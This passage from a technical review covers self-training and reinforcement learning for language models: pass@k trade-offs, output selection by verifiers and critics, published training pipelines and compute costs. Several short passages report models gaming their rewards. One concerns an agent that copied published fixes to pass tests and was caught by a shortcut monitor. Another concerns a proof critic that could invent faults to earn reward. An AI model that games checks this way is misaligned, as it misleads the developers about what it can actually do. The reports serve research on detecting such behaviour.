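The first 150 steps produced most of the pass@1 gain on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. After that, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4. Overfitting to the training problems may therefore explain part of the drop in pass@256. A run with another algorithm, Reinforce++, reached 28.0% pass@1 on new problems, and its pass@256 of 69.7% was slightly above the base model's, so a large gain in pass@1 doesn't have to lower pass@256.

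The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. On the AIME 2024 contest, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model had missed. Yue and colleagues found that a base model gave fairly high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, but they checked only two problems.

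### Guessable answers

A lucky guess counts as a success in these scores, and a model gets many guesses when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. This could favour base models, whose answers usually vary more.

To test whether guessing explains the crossover, Yue and colleagues asked a base model to answer the AIME problems without any reasoning and removed those it occasionally got right. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18 problems. They also read the solutions to problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing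 inflates the scores a little, but it probably doesn't cause the crossover.

They consider guessing a minor concern for programs because it is nearly impossible to pass every unit test by luck. The weak test suites described earlier make this less certain. If each wrong program has a 0.1% chance of passing the tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one of 256 wrong programs will pass.

The best evidence that the crossover is real comes from formal proofs, which avoid the problem because the proof checker Lean accepts only complete and valid ones. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The trained model was clearly better with up to 16 attempts, but the base model was ahead at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts.

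### Evidence that training can go further

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. According to Strozzi, long reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks raised pass@k at every k, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed at every sampling budget. The trained model also coloured larger graphs than any in its training data.

Training length alone can't explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues saw the range of problems the model could solve shrink as training went on. ProRL also penalised the model for moving away from a reference model. When Yue and colleagues tried a small penalty of this kind, pass@128 was much lower and pass@1 was about the same. But ProRL reset its reference model to a recent copy during training, which restrains sudden changes without tying the model permanently to its starting point. This may matter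 over thousands of steps. The variety of ProRL's tasks could matter too, since a single style of solution is less likely to work on all of them.

Exploration is another difference. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, though the base model still solved more problems at large k. They stopped that run after 220 steps, so the range of problems the model could solve also had less time to shrink. None of these experiments changed the factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them ProRL's results depended on.

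Strozzi warns that an apparent zero may only reflect too few tasks or samples, and the 512-attempt check on the video games supports this. The warning is a weaker objection to a rise in pass@k across the whole range of k, because such a rise doesn't depend on a handful of newly solved problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve, which the model then combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it in 12% of attempts. Sampling the base model enough times to find that solution would be impractical, so in practice the training has extended what the model can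 solve.

Standard reinforcement learning can't directly extend what a model can solve because, as in self-training on samples that pass the verifier, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this obstacle and argues that a curriculum can overcome it.

Training data can also include answers that the model didn't write. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored higher than the original at every k. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses an interpreter instead of a stronger model. Qwen3-4B writes short programs and predicts what each will print, and the interpreter supplies the true output. Any program whose output the model gets wrong at least once in four predictions joins the training set with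 the correct output, even if the model never gets it right. The set grew to 2,100 programs over three rounds, and accuracy on a new exam roughly doubled. The experiment doesn't show what happens at large k, but the method avoids the main limit on survivors, because the training answers don't have to come from the generator.

### Why training loses variety

Two models with the same average success rate can differ in pass@k. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@2 of 75%, while a model that always solves one and never solves the other has a pass@2 of 50%. For a given average, pass@k is highest when the success rate is the same on every problem.

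Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning makes success less even across problems. They trained small models on 30,000 mathematics examples for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Across repeated attempts at a problem, the models increasingly wrote the same solution, with the same arithmetic and similar wording. The examples came from an existing data set, not from the models, so repeated training can cause this decline in pass@32 however the data was chosen.

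Their remedy is to average the parameters of a late version of the model with those of an early version:

$$w = \tfrac12\, w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac12\, w_{\text{late}}.$$

The averaged model matched or exceeded the late version's accuracy and recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k. Sampling at a higher temperature also restored variety but lowered pass@1. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, improving more steadily with less data. A developer using self-training can try averaging without changing the selection rule.

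Dang and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning in a model that chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training ends with a single good strategy, because whichever one becomes more frequent by chance earns more reward and so becomes even more frequent. With the penalty, the good strategies keep their original proportions. This is the same distribution that filtering with a verifier is meant to produce, and it is never more varied than the original.

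He and colleagues explain why this matters for theorem proving. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. If the model already proves a theorem in half its attempts, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 stays at practically 100%. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@512 therefore requires making rare proofs more common. He and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct proofs before and after GRPO. Training almost never made the rarest proofs more probable.

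They corrected this by paying more for unlikely successes. The model writes G proofs of a theorem (32 in their experiments), and the rank of a proof runs from the most probable up to G for the least probable. The reward is

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The most probable proof earns about 0.75 if it is valid and the least probable earns 1, while an invalid proof always earns nothing. With 32 attempts at each of the 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707. It proved 7,860 while training with ordinary GRPO and 8,023 with the new reward. Making two updates on each batch instead of one raised this to 8,065. On the 200 other theorems, the new reward improved the score at large k and lowered it slightly at one or two attempts.

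These runs also used a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model, but the penalty alone didn't improve large-k results much. Nearly all the theorems came from a list that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already proved. The gain therefore shows that training can make rare proofs more likely, which is useful even if the base model could already have produced all of them.

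*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also changes the reward. In Strozzi's summary, it attributes lost variety to biases in which outputs training selects and how strongly it reinforces them. *PriFT* (2026) works within fine-tuning, using the pretrained model to weight the training text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier weighting method raised average accuracy by 12.4 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.7, while PriFT raised average accuracy by 17.1 points and pass@16 by 14.1. The training method can therefore greatly affect large-k performance.

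### Self-generated labels against known answers

A model that judges its own outputs may lose accuracy because of wrong labels, as well as losing variety. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels using logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. It was then trained to make the solutions it usually accepted more probable than those it usually rejected. A comparison run used labels from the known answers instead. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

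| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own judgements | Own feedback and revision | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The "own judgements" column shows the best of four acceptance thresholds, so its numbers are slightly inflated. In the revision runs, the model used its own criticism to rewrite a rejected solution, and was trained to prefer the accepted rewrite to the original. This brought the largest model within a point of the result with known answers. The smallest model gained nothing, because its revisions made correct solutions wrong about as often as they fixed incorrect ones.

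After three rounds of self-judged training, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On a set of 500 MATH problems, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. Unlike the generators with crossovers, this model became more reliable without solving fewer problems, at least up to 32 attempts. Qi and colleagues didn't report pass@32 for training with known answers, so the two kinds of label, which led to different pass@1 scores, may not differ in how many problems the trained model can solve.

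The order of the labels also mattered. Training with one self-judged round on easy puzzles and then a round with known answers on harder ones reached 53.3%. Using known answers in both rounds gave the same score, while using known answers first and self-judgement second reached at most 48.0%. A developer who can get accurate labels for only some prompts should probably get them for the harder ones.

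### Two meanings of compounding

Strozzi concludes that self-training does not compound, while *The Verifier is the Curriculum* reports that it does, largely because they define compounding differently. For Strozzi, it means that the gain per round grows, or that the trained model solves more problems than the base model when both get many attempts. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* uses the word to mean that each round adds to the gains of the one before. By that looser definition, Strozzi's generator compounded too, because its score at eight attempts rose in both rounds.

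As far as the evidence goes, the two experiments also agree about what the model can solve. In the video-game experiment, every brief had at least one clean launch in 32 attempts by the second round, so the third round could improve only reliability. In the 512-attempt check, the original generator also solved the briefs it had seemed unable to solve. But because both generators can solve all 25 briefs, this test set is too easy to reveal a crossover like Strozzi's or a real increase in what the model can solve.

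Averaged over three training runs, the gain in the clean-launch rate grew from 4.5 points in the first round to 13.1 in the second and 17.3 in the third. The number of self-generated games in training also grew, from 67 to 186, but this wasn't the only cause. When the team trained on the same number of games as in the first round but took them from a later generator, the clean-launch rate was 22.4% instead of 13.6%. The better generator produced better training data, which is the feedback people usually mean by compounding. On the APPS programming problems, however, the same team's second round added 2.6 points after a first-round gain of 5.3, a slowdown much like the one Strozzi saw.

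### What a selector could change

The selection rule affects how much weight rare solutions get. Even without a critic, keeping only one verified solution per problem stops easy problems from crowding out hard ones.

A critic that scores the usual kind of solution highest could further reduce the variety of solutions kept for each problem. A selector could instead favour solutions that pass the verifier but have low probability under the generator, as He and colleagues' reward does. Some of these may be improbable because they are wrong and passed by luck. A critic could reject those, so a reasonable rule to test would be to keep the least probable solution among those that pass the verifier and that the critic rates as sound.

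If none of the finished outputs for a problem is correct, ranking them can't help, so the critic has to act while the generator is still writing. In the earlier example with 20 steps, the generator solves the problem once in a million attempts. If it proposes several versions of each step and a critic picks a correct one 90% of the time, 12% of the finished solutions will be correct, and a verifier can remove the rest. The tree search that Guan and colleagues used works this way. Revision is another way to get beyond plain sampling. When Qi and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model revise each of 100 solutions once, it fixed 27 wrong ones and made 12 correct ones wrong.

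The earlier experiments with critics mostly measured accuracy in a single attempt, so they can't show whether training on critic-selected solutions lets a model solve problems that the base model can't. A direct test would be to train one generator on solutions from critic-guided search and another on ordinary samples that pass the verifier, using equal compute, then compare both with the base model over several hundred attempts per problem.

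## What published training pipelines use, and what selection costs

Developers of large models have to choose a selection rule without waiting for such experiments, and many describe their choice in technical reports. The choice depends heavily on whether the task's outputs can be checked automatically.

### Tasks with an answer key or tests

Lambert considers DeepSeek's recipe for DeepSeek-R1 the most clearly documented for a reasoning model, and notes that Alibaba and Xiaomi have used similar ones. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the team first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then sampled several solutions to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. A program checked the answers where it could. For some other questions, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the solution with a reference answer. The team also removed solutions with mixed languages, long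 paragraphs or code blocks, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.

DeepSeek-V3's task as a critic was easy because it was given the correct answer. The recipe doesn't rank the correct solutions. The team says it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because a generator learns to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more computing and complicates the pipeline. The team did use a reward model for helpfulness, and in one run its score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. In the last stage of training, they used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

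Both reasons concern reinforcement learning and, as with process scores in mathematics, apply less to a critic that only filters a fine-tuning set.

In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) used a similar check for a 7-billion-parameter model that solves Indian entrance-exam problems. They sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions and kept those with the right answer. About 80% of the correct solutions came from questions that the model had answered correctly all four times. The team used only a tenth of these solutions, which reduced their share to about 29% and left roughly 93,000 solutions in total. They saved the 31,470 questions with no correct solution for reinforcement learning.

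Some reports from 2026 also use simple rules to choose among the attempts that pass the filter. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes models that answer weather questions by writing and running code. About 32% of attempts by the smaller model and 55% by the larger one got full marks and used the required tool. The team kept at most two of these per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Like the structural score for software agents, these rules rank attempts by how the agent worked, without a trained critic.

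*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), about a model for robots and other physical agents, sampled four solutions per query and checked their answers. The team also favoured queries on which the samples agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. But when samples must match a known answer, agreement mostly measures how easy the query is, so this rule gives easy queries more weight, whereas the *Aryabhata* team gave them less. *ActICL* (2026), which trains agents to gather useful examples before answering, kept only samples with valid tool calls, permitted use of resources and a fully correct answer. This left 4,000 examples for each model.

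### An open software-agent pipeline

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempt each of 7,249 software issues ten times. Of the 72,490 attempts, 6,548 (about 9%) passed the tests. The team fine-tuned the model on all the passing attempts for one epoch, with no critic. On SWE-bench Verified, its single-attempt success rate rose from 11.4% to 20.5%, and pass@10 rose from 31.0% to 43.0%. Reinforcement learning later raised the single-attempt rate to 39.0%.

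The untrained model's main problem was badly formatted commands. The team left out of the training loss any turns that caused formatting errors, so much of the first gain may come from learning the command format rather than from better debugging.

There was less than one passing attempt per issue on average, so a critic would have had limited room to rank them. The team put more effort into selecting the issues. They started with 21,336 and removed those with faulty tests, unclear descriptions or very large changes. They also ran the tests 50 times to find any that gave inconsistent results. A language model helped select the training data too, by scoring the quality of the issues rather than the attempts.

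*Marathoner* (2026) also selects training data by tests alone, although a teacher model, Kimi K3, generated the data. Its team kept 40,820 trajectories that passed every unit test and used them to train the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Tests examine only the final code, so they can't tell whether an agent copied the fix. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that one of its agents retrieved a published solution in about 4% of training attempts. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. A filter that only runs tests would therefore keep copied fixes at a higher rate than ordinary work. The team added a monitor that looks for such shortcuts in the agent's commands and penalises them during reinforcement learning. On three benchmarks, the average share of issues that the agent solved with shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. A developer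 could use a similar monitor to filter fine-tuning data.

### Tasks where a critic does more of the work

Ordinary conversation has no reference answers to check replies against, and Meta has long used reward models to select them. *Llama 2* (2023) sampled K replies per prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest. Only the largest model generated these replies, and the smaller models trained on the selected ones.

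*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) combines reward-model selection with checks that vary by task. When pruning the data further, the team counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two methods often picked out different examples, and together they identified more of the good ones than either did alone.

For code, the Llama 3 team first found that training its largest model on the model's own outputs didn't help and could make it worse. They then had the model write a solution and unit tests, ran both, and let it revise whatever failed. They kept only dialogues that passed every check, about one million in total. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

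Some code in chat replies can't run on its own, so earlier Llama models judged it for correctness and style. Keeping only replies with full marks on both lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many hard prompts. The Llama team recovered the loss by revising some of the hardest examples until they passed. Gureja and colleagues found a similar problem with strict tests.

The Llama 3 team filtered its mathematics data with a verifier and then with learned critics. The model generated a varying number of solutions per problem, and the team kept those with the right answer. It then used reward models for whole solutions and for single steps to remove solutions with faulty reasoning. For harder problems, the team used the step-level reward model to guide a tree search.

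The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) also describes using a reward model for both selecting fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning, because the team wanted a signal about the reasoning as well as the answer. They trained the reward model on 618,000 English and Chinese problems with six responses each, about 3.7 million in total. The responses came from models of several sizes and stages of training, which kept the data from being too easy.

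A written proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so DeepSeek trained a critic for proofs. The critic, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the critic earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But on a flawed proof, it could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and included the result in the critic's reward.

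In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without human help. The critic reviewed each proof many times, and the proof got a low score only if the second model confirmed enough of the reviews that reported faults. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof scored 1.

The critic mainly supplied rewards for the generator. Between rounds, the team used rejection sampling to combine the skills of generator and critic in one model, which became the critic at the start of the next round. At test time, the final model wrote 64 proofs of each hard problem, reviewed each proof 64 times, and then refined the best ones. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition.

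Building web pages is another task where tests miss much of what users care about. The Qwen Team built a judge that clicks through each page in a browser and scores what happens. They sampled four pages per prompt from an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus, used the judge to filter them, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. They did not compare this with training on randomly chosen pages, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the judge's filtering.

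### What the choice of rule can tell us

In these reports, developers with reliable answers or tests usually keep the outputs that pass, sometimes up to a limit per prompt. In mathematics, some teams also use a critic to look for faulty reasoning. For conversation, informal proofs and web design, developers rely mainly on a critic to select outputs because no automatic check covers enough of the task.

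This pattern is only weak evidence about which rule trains a better model. A team may choose tests because it already has them, or avoid a critic because running another large model is inconvenient. A successful model also differs from its competitors in size, data and much else. The evidence usually lacks a comparison model trained on the same samples with a different selection rule.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares training on filtered and unfiltered trajectories. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on its own unfiltered trajectories, and 0.421 after training on the filtered ones. The filter prevented a large loss but produced only a small gain over the original model. The comparison doesn't show whether a critic would select better than a verifier.

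*The Verification Horizon* provides a more useful comparison, using the task of writing whole code repositories from a specification. A strong in-house model wrote 19,050 repositories that passed basic checks for problems such as empty output. The same model then scored them, and the team trained the smaller Qwen 3.6 Turbo on those that scored at least 8. Before training, the smaller model's benchmark score was 11.41.

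| Training data | Examples | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 (step 426) | |
| Chosen by the critic | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 (step 426) | |
| All examples | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Training on the critic's choices scored 1.9 points higher at the end than training on a random set of the same size, but training on all the data scored highest. The 1.9-point lead is uncertain because the score of the full-data run fell 2 points between steps 300 and 450, then rose 3.6. The examples also came from a stronger model and had not been filtered by tests. The result supports using a critic when the training set has to stay small, but gives little reason to discard data otherwise.

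### Dense rewards and prompt choice at equal cost

A selection method can look better simply because it uses more compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It compared other methods with a baseline that rewarded only correct final answers, after the same number of generated tokens and again after the same training time.

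One method, a Monte-Carlo step reward, estimates how much each part of a solution raises the chance of success. The team cut each solution at five points and had the model write four continuations from each cut. If the cuts are evenly spaced and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the continuations add up to

$$4\left(\tfrac56+\tfrac46+\tfrac36+\tfrac26+\tfrac16\right)=10$$

times the length of the original solution. They would then take 10/11 of all generated tokens, or 91%, which is the share the team measured. With the same number of tokens, the baseline made 584 updates and the step reward only 50.

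The table gives the difference in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points. The first four rows are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Method | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Step reward, four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Step reward, one continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic that adjusts the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Critic that chooses prompts | +0.8 | +0.5 |
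| Critic that chooses prompts, Qwen3-0.6B | +1.7 | +1.0 |

After the same number of updates, the step reward with four continuations was 1.5 points ahead of the baseline. Anyone comparing the methods by updates would therefore have picked the one that performed worst for the compute it used.

The critic that chose prompts needed much less compute. It was a simple regression on the model's internal state after processing a problem, and it predicted how often the model would solve that problem. Each update drew 24 candidate problems and trained on the six with predicted success rates closest to one half, plus two others chosen at random. Attempts at problems near one half are most likely to earn the mixed rewards that GRPO needs.

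Choosing at random from the same 24 problems didn't produce the gain. But on the main problem set, only two of the six models improved significantly, and a better learning rate brought the baseline within half a point of the critic's result.

The successful critic chose problems before the model wrote any solutions, so its gains don't show that a critic can choose good outputs. The 14.3-point loss doesn't directly apply to output selection either. The step reward needs new continuations for every update, whereas a developer can train a critic once and use it to select many outputs.

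### The cost of a kept row

A similar calculation is possible for output selection. Let generating one candidate cost 1, checking it cost $v$ and scoring it cost $s$. If each of $k$ candidates passes with probability $p$, the keep-all rule costs $(1+v)/p$ per kept row. Sampling until one candidate passes, up to a limit of $k$, costs the same per row. If the developer keeps only the critic's top survivor for each prompt, the cost is

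$$\frac{k(1+v)+kps}{1-(1-p)^k}+\frac{T}{R},$$

where $T$ is the cost of training the critic and $R$ is the number of rows it will ever select.

The table uses invented but plausible compute figures. It assumes that half the candidates pass, that checking one takes 0.05 units, and that the critic chooses from eight candidates per prompt. A trained critic scores an output in a single pass, which takes 0.1 units, while writing a judgement takes as much compute as writing a solution. Training the critic uses one existing labelled candidate per kept row and takes 1.5 units.

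| Rule | Sampling | Checking | Critic training | Critic scoring | Total per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every survivor | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Keep the first survivor, then stop | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Trained critic picks one | 8.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 10.3 |
| Prompted judge picks one | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.0 | 12.4 |
| Prompted judge, 64 judgements per survivor | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 257 | 265 |

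Most of the extra compute for a trained critic goes to sampling candidates that the critic then discards. If the developer has already sampled and checked eight candidates per prompt, scoring the ones that passed adds only about 5% to the compute used. Scoring takes a larger share when judgements are long or repeated, and with 64 reviews of each output, sampling is only a small part of the total.

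Producing the labels can also take more compute than training the critic. If a developer labels steps as *Math-Shepherd* does, with eight completions from each step of a ten-step solution, each labelled solution needs about 36 solutions' worth of extra text, by the same reasoning as before. Labelling one solution per kept row would more than quadruple the trained critic's total. If the developer labels 10,000 solutions and uses the critic to select a million rows, labelling adds less than 0.4 solutions' worth of text per row.

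Hard prompts require a lot of compute under any selection rule. If 5% of candidates pass, keeping all of them takes 21 units of compute per row. Using a trained critic with eight candidates per prompt takes about 27, but prompts with at least one passing candidate have only 1.2 on average, so the critic seldom has more than one to choose from. Sampling 64 candidates raises that average to about three but takes about 72 units per row. A critic therefore requires the most compute on the prompts where passing outputs are most likely to be wrong. Improving the tests may be a better use of resources, given the gains from strict checks in the programming experiments.

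Fine-tuning time also affects the choice. In the baseline runs of Singh, Chen and colleagues, updating the model took 61% of the time, so training on a token took longer than generating it. Using a critic to keep one solution per prompt instead of four could save more time than the critic takes to run. But keeping the first solution that passes the verifier saves just as much fine-tuning time without a critic, so a critic is worth running only if its picks train a better model than those first solutions do.

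DeepSeek's published costs suggest that a large developer can afford sampling. Creating the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly 22 GPU-seconds, or just over one cent, for each of about 805,000 examples. Quadrupling the spending on data would have raised the project's total by only about 10%, so sampling cost alone is unlikely to explain why the team didn't rank its correct solutions. For software agents, each attempt can take dozens of steps, and Golubev and colleagues needed about 11 attempts for every trajectory they kept.
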